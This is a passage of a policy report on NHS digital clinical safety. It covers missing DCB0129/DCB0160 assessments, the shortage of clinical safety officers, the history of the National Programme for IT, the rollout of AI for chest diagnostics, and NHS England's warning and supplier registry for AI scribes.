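| All | 27.5 | 25.6% | 17.3% | 70.1% |

The 70.1% comes from the 143 organisations that answered every question. They had neither report for 5,982 of their 8,536 tools. The paper's estimate that more than 10,000 tools lack documented assurance is a projection to all 14,747 tools. It assumes that organisations without full figures resemble the rest, but they may well be worse, since some said they had no central register of their clinical systems.

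Organisations that listed more tools tended to have documents for a smaller share of them. The mean rate of full assurance per organisation was 34.7%, twice the rate for all tools combined. For example, if one trust lists 10 tools, all assured, and another lists 200, of which 20 are assured, their average rate is 55%, but only 14% of the 210 tools are assured.

A small safety team with too many tools to cover would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how organisations count their tools. One trust listed three tools and another 1,115, and one organisation counted only its "five core EPR [electronic patient record] systems". A trust that leaves out minor software probably leaves out the tools least likely to have documents, which raises its rate.

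The requests covered only tools already in use. The responses show that trusts often use software without a documented safety assessment, but they leave out products that trusts postponed or rejected because nobody could assess them. The study therefore cannot show how often staff shortages delay adoption.

### Why each deployment needs its own assessment

The 14,747 tools are deployments, so a product that 40 trusts use counts 40 times. The researchers counted this way because each organisation has to make its own DCB0160 assessment, even if a neighbouring trust has already assessed the same product. The maker can reuse its DCB0129 report for every customer, but some of the risk comes from how a hospital sets up the software, what the software connects to and who uses it.

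The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, reported the case of a four-year-old girl who needed 1,520 units of a blood-thinning drug twice a day. A doctor accidentally prescribed 15,000. The hospital had recently extended an electronic prescribing system from its adult wards to its children's department. The system's quick list encouraged the doctor to select an adult strength of the drug, and the doctor then had to replace the dose the system had filled in. The girl received five of the excessive doses, which contributed to bleeding around her brain. An assessment of the same software for adult wards would not have needed to cover this hazard.

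A testing programme cited in HSSIB's 2026 investigation, *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, found that trusts using the same manufacturer's prescribing system differ markedly in how well it catches dangerous prescriptions. Several manufacturers told the investigators that they were responsible for a system's safety only until a hospital configured it, after which the hospital owned the risk. HSSIB contrasts this with civil aviation, where the manufacturer must approve changes to safety-critical software, including how a customer configures it.

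Much of the work in clinical safety checks is still the same across trusts. Hospital staff complained to HSSIB that each organisation had to "reinvent the wheel", and Oskrochi and colleagues want trusts to be able to share their assessments.

### About one full-time officer per organisation

In *Unfit for the future?*, published in BMJ Innovations in August 2026, Roy-Highley and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, analysed the written comments in that study's replies and its previously unpublished figures on clinical safety officers. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, 163 organisations said how many hours their officers worked. The average was equivalent to about one full-time officer per organisation, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in ICBs.

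The follow-up reports 211 replies and 14,848 tools, up from 204 and 14,747 in the first paper. It also reports 37 organisations claiming exemptions, one more than before. Most likely, seven replies arrived after the first paper's cut-off in June 2025 and added 101 tools. The difference is too small to affect the results, and the share of tools without documents is still 70%.

The written comments suggest that even one full-time officer is an overestimate, because officers typically do this work on top of another job. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time they spent on the standards. Eleven had added the role to the job of a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. A chief nurse has the authority to stop a risky deployment but, as the researchers point out, is among the people with the least time to examine it.

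There may be no great shortage of people with the basic training. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, which accompanied a public consultation in summer 2026, says that care organisations and manufacturers have thousands of trained officers, but the 163 organisations that reported hours had the equivalent of roughly 180 full-time officers between them. Oskrochi and colleagues say that an officer typically qualifies after nine to 12 hours of instruction, much of it online. A trust can therefore train a clinician in two days, but must then release them from other work to make the assessments.

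### Nineteen hours per tool

If a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, a trust with 1.3 officers has 2,080 hours. The mean trust in the first study has 107 tools, which leaves about 19 hours a year for each one, or roughly half a working week. In that time, the officer has to assess the tool if it is new, review the assessment when the software changes and look into any incidents.

DCB0160 requires a risk management plan, a hazard log, a safety case and a summary report for each tool. The officer also needs to talk to the people who will use the software. Manufacturers and trust staff told HSSIB that suppliers may now update prescribing software continuously rather than every few months. Some hospitals said suppliers do not always send a revised safety case with an upgrade, so the officer may have to use the release notes to work out what has changed.

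Trusts vary widely around this average. The median trust has 49 tools, so 1.3 officers would have about 42 hours for each. At the trust with 1,115 tools, they would have less than two hours for each. If other duties took up half of the officers' reported time, the average of 19 hours would fall below 10. The two averages used in the calculation also come from different groups of trusts, because some reported their tools but not their officers' hours.

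Tools also need different amounts of attention. Nineteen hours a year may be plenty for a simple program that has not changed since its last review. Those hours would cover little of the work for a referral agent, because the officer would have to consider mistakes at every step and in every clinic the agent books for. Oskrochi and colleagues do not report how long an assessment takes, so the average alone does not show that trusts have too few officers.

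### Whether the shortage explains the missing assessments

The first paper does not analyse officers' hours, and BMJ Group's account of the follow-up gives average hours and compliance rates but not the correlation between them. It is therefore an inference that trusts with fewer officers assess fewer tools. The researchers collected both sets of figures and could test this, but they have not released the data from the first study because the results could damage the reputations of the organisations involved.

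Comparing integrated care boards (ICBs) with trusts is a crude test of whether officers' time affects assurance. An ICB with 0.4 of an officer and the mean of eight tools has about 79 officer hours per tool, four times as many as a trust. ICBs had full assurance for 39.8% of their tools, compared with 16.7% in trusts. This is consistent with time mattering, but ICBs do different work and use different software, and nine of the 16 organisations with no assessments were ICBs.

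People who work in clinical safety do blame the staffing shortage. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of clinical safety officers, called the first study's findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He said the gap would remain unless the number of officers and supporting staff rose in proportion to the number of tools. Digital Health Networks' *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025) lists insufficient capacity and a lack of funding among the concerns of officers the council surveyed in 2024. The officers also described pressure to finish quickly, which can turn an assessment into a "tick-box" exercise.

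HSSIB's investigators came to a similar view after visiting six acute trusts of different sizes. They found that safety officers may not have enough resources and that some trusts lack the skills to check what suppliers tell them. Staff also repeatedly raised the effects of job cuts, especially in roles away from patients. In HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026), senior investigator Clare Crowley said that not all trusts have the "capacity, capability or support" to check rigorously that their prescribing software is safe. HSSIB's evidence is more independent than that of the officers or the researchers because HSSIB does not sell safety services. Oskrochi is a paid clinical safety officer, and his co-author Keith Grimes founded Curistica, a consultancy that provides such services to the NHS.

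Even so, the researchers do not put the problem down to staffing alone. Grimes and Oskrochi, in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, write that "better resourcing alone will not solve this problem". The follow-up names four causes that reinforce one another:

- Staff have a poor understanding of the standards.
- Organisations have weak governance, often without a register of the tools they use.
- The processes for obtaining and carrying out assessments do not work well.
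- Organisations treat the safety officer's work as an addition to another job.

The replies contain plenty of evidence of misunderstanding. Some organisations refused to answer, citing exemptions meant for preventing crime or protecting health and safety, and the researchers took this as a sign that those organisations did not know what clinical safety meant. One organisation said its buyers did not request the manufacturer's DCB0129 report because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that nobody recorded whether they had. Another began its clinical safety work only in 2022 and decided to exclude existing systems unless it upgraded them.

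The figures for the two reports also suggest that a lack of officers' time is not the only problem. A trust only has to request the maker's DCB0129 report, read it and file it. If trusts followed the procedure but ran out of time for their own assessments, many tools would have the maker's report alone, but only 8.7% of all tools did. Organisations had no DCB0129 report for about three-quarters of their tools. For most of those, they had made no assessment of their own either, so the process seems never to have started.

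A shortage of officers could still be part of the reason. In Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025), Faye Clough, who leads clinical safety engineering at Northumbria Healthcare, a trust in north-east England, described how a trust might buy software without involving its safety officer. She compared buying software without the maker's assessment to buying a house without a survey. An officer who also has a full clinical workload is easier to leave out of a purchase. According to trust staff who spoke to HSSIB, some suppliers also refuse to share their safety documents until a trust has signed a contract, and the trust has little leverage over them afterwards.

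### Standards that nobody enforces

NHS England explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the two standards. This is a weaker legal duty than a duty to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements and NHS England itself describes them as mandatory. A change in the law in July 2025 allows for a duty to comply, but only for revised versions, which NHS England has yet to issue. The standard NHS contract also requires trusts to follow the current standards.

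No national body checks whether trusts comply with the clinical safety standards. HSSIB found that NHS England receives no information on compliance and takes no action when a trust fails to comply. Staff at NHS England thought the task fell to the Care Quality Commission. The commission told the investigators that it did not enforce the standards, although its inspectors could ask a trust for evidence of compliance. It might be able to confirm that a safety case existed but would be unlikely to judge its quality, because that takes technical skills. Chief pharmacists said that some inspectors asked about DCB0160 and others did not.

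HSSIB's predecessor recommended in 2022 that the commission consider making compliance part of its regulation of electronic prescribing. HSSIB made much the same recommendation in May 2026. Clinical safety has no equivalent of NHS Digital's cyber security inspections.

Differences in staffing, leadership or understanding would have to explain why five trusts had both reports for all their tools while six had no reports, because the lack of enforcement applies to every trust. Weak enforcement may explain why short-staffed trusts give clinical safety a lower priority. Staff at one trust told HSSIB that failing to meet other mandatory standards, such as those for information governance, did have consequences. A manager who cannot staff both kinds of work has an obvious reason to put the enforced one first.

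Oskrochi and colleagues argue that full compliance is possible because one trust achieved it with 50 tools, about as many as the median trust has. That is a fair point, but they do not say how many officers the trust had or how thorough its assessments were. Jeeves doubts that trusts with many old systems can catch up. He recommends that they score each system for risk and write new safety cases for the systems that would benefit most.

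### What a missing document means

A hospital that has no report for a tool may still have tested it thoroughly before launch. It may never have written up the results in the required form, or it may have lost the file. Some systems are older than the standards, which date from 2009. The officers' council has argued that software that has run for years without trouble probably poses less risk.

Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, because software faults can go unnoticed for a long time. QRISK2, a widely used calculator of heart disease risk, gave wrong results in one supplier's GP record system for seven years, affecting at least 260,000 patients. Incident reports are unlikely to settle the disagreement. HSSIB searched more than 540,000 national safety incident records and found 127 that staff had attributed specifically to electronic prescribing. Most of those 127 reports gave little idea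 of what had gone wrong.

A report on file also does not prove that anyone checked carefully. The researchers know of safety cases that were lightly edited templates, that nobody had updated after the software changed, or that an organisation had copied from elsewhere without adapting them to its own wards. They did not assess the quality of the reports they counted. The share of tools with a sound, current assessment could therefore be higher or lower than 17.3%.

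The figures are an even weaker measure of security scrutiny, because the study did not cover security reviews by trusts' IT departments. A tool without a safety case may have passed such a review, and a tool with both safety reports may never have had one. If trusts do give priority to the standards that carry consequences, their security paperwork may be in better order than their clinical safety paperwork.

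NHS England's 2025 focus groups concluded that the two standards do not adequately address AI or cyber security. In a consultation that ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, NHS England asked whether the standards should include specific security requirements and what support safety officers would need to assure cyber security. The possible answers to the question about support included training and access to security specialists. A separate question about officers' other needs included "protected time for safety activities" as an option. If the revised standards cover security, part of that work will fall to clinicians who already fit their safety duties around another job.

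## NHS software buying, from the National Programme for IT to AI for chest scans

In the 2000s the British government tried to buy the main hospital record systems for all of England at once, through the National Programme for IT. After that failed, trusts began choosing these systems themselves and took over much of their maintenance. In 2023 NHS England tried an approach between the two, paying regional groups of trusts to buy AI that examines chest scans. Researchers followed the groups through the process.

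The National Programme involved ordinary software. The chest-scan tools are AI but not agents, because they mark or rank images and a person makes every clinical decision. In both cases, most of the evidence is about buying and launching software, and security was one check among several.

### What the government bought centrally

The programme began in 2002. According to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), its expected total cost was £11.4 billion, of which the Department of Health and the NHS had spent £6.4 billion by March 2011. About £2 billion had gone on national systems, including the N3 broadband network, the NHSmail secure email service, a system for storing and sharing X-rays electronically, and the Spine, a group of applications that supports shared patient records. By 2011 N3 and the Spine were complete and in routine use.

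The central aim was a detailed electronic record for every patient. In 2003 and 2004 the Department signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with Accenture, BT, Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) and Fujitsu. Each company was to supply record systems to the trusts in its part of England by the end of 2007 and add the remaining functions by 2010.

The Department had centralised the choice of product and the contract, but trusts still trained their staff, planned the launch and decided whether to accept the system as meeting their requirements. The Department said it did not pay a supplier for a system until the trust had confirmed that it was working.

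### Why the record systems failed

The original contracts covered 171 systems for acute hospitals. Accenture handed its contracts to CSC in 2007, and the Department terminated Fujitsu's in 2008. By March 2011, 122 of the systems were still under contract, and the companies had delivered 19 of them. The National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on record systems so far was not value for money. The Department replied that the money had not been wasted, since more than half of England's trusts had received a system of some kind.

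Much of the trouble arose because hospitals differed more than the contracts allowed for. The Department told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that suppliers had to customise systems for individual organisations more than anyone had expected. The Department and Fujitsu disputed whether the changes the Department wanted were new requirements or repairs to make the system usable. In London, the Department halved the number of acute hospital systems and dropped 1,243 GP practices and the ambulance service, yet the £1,021 million price fell by only £73 million. The saving was small partly because the Department was now paying BT more to tailor the systems to each trust.

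Edward Leigh, then the committee's chairman, said that systems were late or disappointed clinicians, and that many staff remained unenthusiastic. He also warned in UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) that taxpayers might have to pay suppliers even if trusts refused the systems. His successor, Margaret Hodge, called the one-size-fits-all approach a "massive risk" that had proved unworkable, according to UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The Independent reported the committee's conclusion that the programme had been beyond the Department's capacity to deliver, which suggests that national bodies can also lack the staff to manage what they take on.

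The auditors also criticised how the Department judged whether the software worked. It counted a function as proven once one NHS organisation was using it in one setting, such as a single ward, and assumed that any other organisation could then use it too. On that measure, 91% of the functions of the acute hospital system for London and the South were proven. The National Audit Office thought this could be too optimistic, because earlier deliveries had not transferred so easily from one hospital to the next. The same difficulty appeared later in the prescribing error that HSSIB investigated, in which a system set up for adult wards contributed to a child's overdose.

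### What local organisations gained and lost

The Department began to retreat in September 2009, when it announced a more locally led approach. From that December, acute trusts could keep their existing systems and add only the parts they needed. Collins's *Summary of today’s National Audit Office report on £11.4bn NHS IT scheme* reproduces a May 2011 statement in which the Department agreed that "the original vision was flawed". Contracts continued after the programme ended, and in UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013), the committee member Richard Bacon complained that the separate parts were "still racking up big costs".

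Trusts gained the freedom to choose software that suited their own wards and to build on what they had. But the National Audit Office warned that when the contracts expired in 2015–16, responsibility for supporting the systems would pass from the Department to the organisations using them, which had no direct contracts with the suppliers. Nobody had settled what those organisations would be liable for or how they would pay to move to a new supplier. The government was also about to abolish the regional health authorities that oversaw the work.

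The programme's lasting contribution to security was shared infrastructure. No hospital had to build its own national network connection or secure email service, and about 440,000 people were actively using NHSmail by 2011. Those services stayed national when the choice of record systems became local. Local organisations were responsible for patching their own computers, however, and in 2017 WannaCry spread to those computers over N3, the national network. The end of the programme may have added to the load on local IT teams, but nobody measured their security before and after, so we cannot tell whether the change contributed to the attack.

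Because local choice meant that trusts ran many different systems, the Department also needed common standards so that the systems could exchange information, and a way to accredit suppliers that met those standards. It expected this work to cost at least £220 million. NHS England later divided the work of buying AI in a similar way, with a national body vetting suppliers and local organisations choosing among them.

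### £21 million for chest scans

NHS England announced the AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023. The fund gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, which are regional groups of trusts that work together on scanning. Researchers count 66 trusts in the programme, out of 124 acute trusts in England, while NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* gives the number as 64. The money was meant to cut backlogs and relieve pressure on staff, so a staff shortage was one reason for buying the AI tools.

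In nine of the ten networks the researchers studied, the software examined chest X-rays. The other network bought a tool for CT scans. Most used the software to look for signs of lung cancer, and eight also used it to move urgent images to the front of the queue. Staff had to assess each image themselves before they looked at the AI's assessment.

Researchers from University College London, the Nuffield Trust (a health think tank) and the University of Cambridge evaluated the programme in two phases. In the first, during 2024, they held 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. They studied ten networks and, in more depth, six trusts within three of them. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues report in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* that two other networks did not take part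 because they felt they lacked the capacity. One had joined late and the other was having serious trouble with the launch. The results may therefore understate how hard the most stretched networks found the work.

Suppliers first had to get onto a national list. According to *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), this required evidence on cyber security and compliance with medical device rules, among other things. Suppliers also had to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, a less demanding version of the standard that NHS Digital had used to inspect trusts. The certificate covers a company's own IT and gives little indication of how its product will behave once a hospital has connected it to patient records.

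Each network then set up a panel of clinicians, IT staff and managers to choose among four to nine bids. Some panel members told the researchers they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. They also received so much technical paperwork that they could easily have missed something important. Some networks therefore asked each member to read only the parts that matched their expertise.

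### Where the time went

NHS England expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and trusts to start using the tools in December. The three networks that the researchers followed closely were all late.

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | Tool in clinical use | Months late at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September to December 2024 | 9 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July to December 2024 | 7 |
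| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 13 |

Across the programme, the first trusts went live in April or May 2024 (the two publications give different months). The tools were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025, which left 23 trusts without a working tool a year and a half after the planned start.

The plan was part of the problem, because it allowed about a month between signing a contract and using the software on patients. Networks B and C also lost most of their time before signing contracts, so the local safety and data protection reviews cannot account for most of their delay. Unsuccessful bidders questioned the decisions and in some cases brought legal challenges, and one radiologist called this the lengthiest part of the process. Networks had no authority to sign for their member trusts, so some had to find a lead trust to sign and others left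 each trust to sign for itself, which added several weeks. Panels had to meet over Christmas and during junior doctors' strikes.

Once the contracts were signed, existing IT slowed the work inside each trust, chiefly because it differed from one hospital to the next. The National Programme had put digital X-ray storage into every trust by 2011, but trusts in the same network now often used different suppliers' systems, and staff had to connect and test the AI separately on each. One network had already bought a single system for all its hospitals. A radiologist there said a colleague had compared other projects to "skateboarding on gravel" and this one to skateboarding on concrete. Another network took the opportunity to move its trusts onto a common system, which delayed this project but should help with later tools.

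Trusts also ran their own approval procedures for clinical safety and information governance, the rules on who may see and share patient data. Their forms and committees differed, and many trusts would not or could not process paperwork in another trust's format. Some committees met so rarely that a project could wait weeks for a signature. At one trust, the clinical safety officer reviewed the hazards during an extended project meeting instead of leaving the review in a queue, and approval came sooner.

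Few trusts had a dedicated project manager, so much of this work fell to radiographers, radiology managers and image storage administrators who already had other jobs. A reporting radiographer told Ramsay and colleagues that without a project manager "we're making it up as we're going along". A network manager said that the trust with a dedicated one was "flying ahead" of the others. In the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), Kevin Herbert, a health economist on the team, said that some staff had left their normal duties entirely to run the project, and that putting non-specialists in charge had sometimes delayed the launch.

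These accounts are the best evidence so far that staff shortages slow the adoption of AI, though the researchers did not compare staffing levels with launch dates across the 66 trusts. The people involved described a direct link, and Ramsay and colleagues found that the pressures that made trusts want the software also left them too little time to install it.

Interviewees complained of slow approvals, and the checks did delay launches. Several features of the programme made such delays more likely. NHS England met the networks weekly to monitor their progress. The software could not work until a trust's IT staff had connected it to the imaging systems, which gave the trust an obvious point at which to stop and ask for approval. Outside funding also meant that a trust did not have to choose between buying the tool and paying for other things. Ramsay and colleagues warn that their findings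 may apply less where services buy AI without such funding. None of these conditions applies when a practice signs up for a cheap subscription on its own.

Delay created some pressure to hurry. One network lead worried that a two-year contract kept running while hospital departments gave the project low priority, which risked "squandering the opportunity". A trust that has spent half its contract period on preparation has a reason to rush the remaining work.

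### What the repeated reviews found

The ten networks received bids from 16 suppliers but chose only two, with one network still undecided, so many trusts were reviewing the same product. The Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey* features a radiographer who had worked for one supplier, Harrison, on deploying its software at 43 trusts. Even if only half of those trusts did their own full review, they would have produced more than 20 safety assessments of similar software.

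Some networks tried to share the work of assessment. One radiologist hoped that a single trust would do the assessment and the rest would use it, but found that "each Trust will want to follow their own procedures". The UK government made a similar complaint about cancer screening in *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*, saying that when one trust finds a tool effective, every other trust has to start testing it from scratch. The government was announcing a £6 million national platform to solve that problem, so it had a reason to put the case strongly.

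A radiologist who led one of the networks thought the reviews achieved little. The radiologist told Ramsay and colleagues that the safety sign-off went through all the committees, and at the end "there's no change to actually what we're doing". This is one person's view, and people running a late project tend to be impatient with committees. The reviews may also have changed nothing because the plan was already sound.

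At least one trust found during its local hazard assessment that access to the diagnostic system was not set for each individual, so it could not use the system to restrict the AI to trained staff. The trust decided to keep a formal log of who had been trained, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the staff change more often. Some other trusts avoided this problem because their IT systems could restrict the AI to trained staff.

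No national assessment of the product could have found that weakness, because it lay in how one hospital managed its accounts. It is also the closest thing to a security finding in the published evaluation. If software only displays suggestions, the worst result of loose access is probably that an untrained doctor relies on it too much. If an agent can change records or book appointments, the same arrangement would leave the hospital unsure who had instructed it.

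One example does not show how often local reviews are worth the time. The researchers collected patient safety risk assessments and data protection impact assessments from the sites, so it should be possible to compare them and count the hazards that appear in only one or two. Nobody has published such a comparison. If the twentieth trust to assess a product usually finds only what the first found, most of the review could be done once.

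Ramsay and colleagues suggest that the NHS consider buying such tools nationally, which would free the networks to help trusts launch them. They also recommend simpler governance, with shared templates and named people trusts can ask for help. This proposal is much narrower than the National Programme, since each hospital would connect the software and prepare its own staff.

### Whether waiting was safer

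How much the delay harmed patients depends on how much the tools help them. One common use, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, seems to help very little. The LungIMPACT trial, at five NHS trusts, randomly varied whether AI did this. According to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, the median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients did not get a cancer diagnosis or start treatment significantly sooner, and their cancers were at a similar stage at diagnosis.

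*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that GPs request. Eight of the ten networks in the evaluation had planned to use it for prioritisation. Four listed GP referrals among the images the AI would examine, but the published figures do not show how many of those four also planned to prioritise. The trial did not test whether AI helps as a second reader, so trusts that waited may have missed some benefit from that use. In the evaluation's second phase, the researchers found that the tools slightly reduced overall costs, but Nuffield Trust reports negligible gains in patients' health.

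A randomised trial is better evidence of what the AI did than the government's figures, though those look more impressive. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million people. It says radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, against eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If the eight days applied only to complex cases, the two figures cover different groups of patients. Hospitals were also changing other things at the time, such as how they coded and shared out their scans.

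So for these tools, waiting was probably safe. It might have been wiser still to wait for the trial, which reported in March 2026.

The delay gave less protection after the launch. The fund required trusts to supply figures on their performance before and after the AI arrived, and seven networks struggled to produce even the "before" figures quickly. Many trusts had no analyst to compile them. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, told the Nuffield Trust he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. He was also surprised that this had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got the money. The trusts the team studied most closely may have been better equipped than average, because the team planned to pick them partly for the likely quality of their data (Ramsay, 2025, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial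 Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*).

A committee can delay a launch until the paperwork is complete, but nothing forces a trust to check the tool once it is running, and a trust without an analyst does not. For chest X-rays, a member of staff still reads every image, which limits the harm. A hospital that took the same approach to an AI agent would examine it thoroughly at launch but hardly at all afterwards.

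Nor can careful buying guard against everything. One supplier went bankrupt, and a trust had to stop using its tool.

The other danger of delay is that staff find their own tools while they wait. This was unlikely in the chest programme, because a radiologist cannot easily connect unapproved software to a hospital's image store. It is much easier with a chatbot such as the one the GP trainees were using. An agent that needs its own account on the patient record system cannot start without the IT department, but one that works through a web browser might use whatever its user has already logged in to. If a hospital spends a year reviewing a browser-based agent, staff may use it throughout that year without the hospital knowing. The evaluators of the chest programme did not study unapproved use or estimate how common it is.

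### The 2026 figures and the next round of funding

The programme eventually reached all or nearly all its hospitals. *Healing "pilotitis"* (2026), Civil Service World's July interview with Rob Dale, NHS England's head of AI diagnostics, reports in its introduction that the tools were in everyday use across 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England. That was every trust in the programme if it covered 64, as NHS England's page states, or all but two if it covered 66. The rollout had been planned for the end of 2023 but did not get past the 43 trusts that the evaluators had counted until some time between the summers of 2025 and 2026.

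In June 2026 the UK government announced another £20 million to bring the technology to every trust in England by 2029. If all of it goes to the trusts still without the tools, each will get roughly what a trust got in the first round. They will have about three years, which is far more realistic than the six months NHS England allowed in 2023. The announcement gives no separate figure for project managers, analysts or safety reviews. Cancer Research UK welcomed the money but said that faster diagnosis would also need "sufficient workforce, capacity and well-designed pathways".

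Trusts in the second round can learn from those in the first, and several may be buying products that dozens of hospitals have already assessed. They may also be less ready than the first group. Networks applied for the original fund, and at least one network accepted only trusts that could name a local champion for the software. The remaining hospitals probably include some that had no one to take that role.

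National programmes are growing again. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* describes how the service will spend £10 billion on technology over three years, including on cyber security, national rollouts of AI and a Single Patient Record that specialists across the NHS can see. The National Programme for IT set out to build a very similar record in 2002. This time hospitals will receive the record while they are also installing AI, and many of the same IT and clinical safety staff will have to deal with both.

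## AI scribes and the NHS warning on non-compliant products

An AI scribe, which the NHS also calls ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the notes or a letter for the clinician to check. A doctor can start a scribe on a phone or in a web browser, whereas hospitals could not use the chest-scan software until their IT staff had connected it to the image store. In June 2025, six weeks after publishing its first guidance on scribes, NHS England told trusts and GP practices to stop dealing with suppliers that did not meet its standards. By then, non-compliant products were in wide use.

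Most AI scribes are not agents, because a clinician approves what they write. The standards behind the NHS warning cover clinical safety and data protection as well as security. Press reports of the warning do not say which standards the products failed or how many organisations used the products, so the episode is only indirect evidence about security review.

### From encouragement to warning

NHS England wanted its organisations to use AI scribes, and it was asking for local checks before it issued any warning. In *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an overview for board members published on 27 April 2025, it called scribes an "important opportunity" to improve care and productivity. In guidance for IT leaders, summarised in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), it asked buyers to assign a clinical safety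 officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and carry out a DPIA.

On 9 June Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS organisations about suppliers who were approaching them directly. He said that many of these vendors "have not complied with basic NHS governance standards", according to extracts published by Sky News (2025). HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that he told recipients to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with any non-compliant supplier. He also warned that the trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product.

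Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from a committee that represents local GPs, lists NHS England's requirements for suppliers. They had to meet the DTAC and DSPT standards and hold Cyber Essentials Plus, which NHS Digital had used to inspect trusts. They also needed a penetration test, in which an accredited firm tries to break into the product, and evidence that the product had brought benefits in real NHS use. Any scribe that summarised medical information had to be registered as a class 1 medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A scribe that produced diagnoses, management plans or referrals needed at least class 2a.

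The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, then advised practices to pause using scribes if they were in any doubt. Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that the union wanted GPs to complete the safety and data protection assessments before using a scribe. The union also warned that GPs were responsible for a scribe even if it came bundled with other IT tools. A practice that acquired a scribe this way might not realise it had anything new to assess.

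The government's message was less clear. On 12 June, three days after the letter, Wes Streeting, then health secretary, told a conference he had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using scribes before their practice or trust had caught up. He said he was not encouraging this, but he welcomed it as a sign that staff wanted change.

### How a scribe gets in without a review

Price-Forbes also said the products were reaching clinicians "as free trials or through direct commissioning, both by individuals and organisations", according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025). When a trust buys software in the usual way, procurement staff have a chance to ask for the DTAC evidence. A free trial needs no purchase order, and a doctor who pays for a subscription personally may never speak to the procurement team. In a survey reported in *Use of AI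 scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026), the reason GPs gave most often for choosing their scribe was a colleague's recommendation.

A doctor who uses an AI scribe benefits immediately. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face to face care* (2026) estimates that a scribe could save up to two or three minutes per consultation. If every consultation saved that much, a GP who sees 25 patients in a day would save 50 to 75 minutes.

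The risks of an AI scribe take longer to appear than its benefits and fall on more people. A supplier might store recordings from thousands of consultations, and a leak could come to light long after a practice had stopped using the product. An error in the notes might affect a patient months later, when another doctor relies on them. The clinician could be liable, but any one consultation is unlikely to lead to a claim. Reviewing the product takes hours of the practice's time before it has saved any.

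NHS England has since restricted trials. Version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, issued in July 2026, allows pilots of up to four months but does not exempt suppliers from the standards during them. Organisations should also seek assurance from their ICB and regional team before starting a pilot. The guidance is for chief information officers, but few GP practices have one. NHS England also says it is not meant for people who want to use a tool outside their organisation's supervision.

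It is unclear how many people stopped using scribes because of the 2025 letter. Of the 136 past users in the survey by Derksen and colleagues, only 12 gave an official request to stop as a reason. More mentioned a lack of support from their practice or worries about liability. The letter may have added to those worries, so its effect could be larger than the 12 answers suggest.

### What the supplier registry checks

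In January 2026 NHS England opened a national registry to help buyers find suppliers that had provided evidence of meeting its standards. It started with 19 suppliers and had 30 by 8 October. Price-Forbes had called the plan a "tactical response" to how the NHS was using the technology, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*.

The notice to suppliers, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), asked each applicant for:

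- a completed DTAC assessment, with the certificates it requires
- proof of class 1 device registration and of safety monitoring after sale
- evidence of benefit in the NHS, such as a case study
- a video of up to three minutes for each function
- a document on the product's accuracy, limits and bias
- a price list and details of how the product connects to patient record systems
- a declaration signed by an authorised officer of the company

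A procurement hub run by a regional NHS support organisation checks that nothing is missing and reviews the videos. It aims to finish within two weeks and keeps the documents for buyers to consult. Suppliers are responsible for updating them.

NHS England calls this work "preliminary completion checks". The published process does not include testing the software or judging whether the supplier has fixed the weaknesses that a penetration test found. Suppliers self-certify, but outside testers will have examined some of their security. The penetration test may not have covered every function a particular hospital wants to use.

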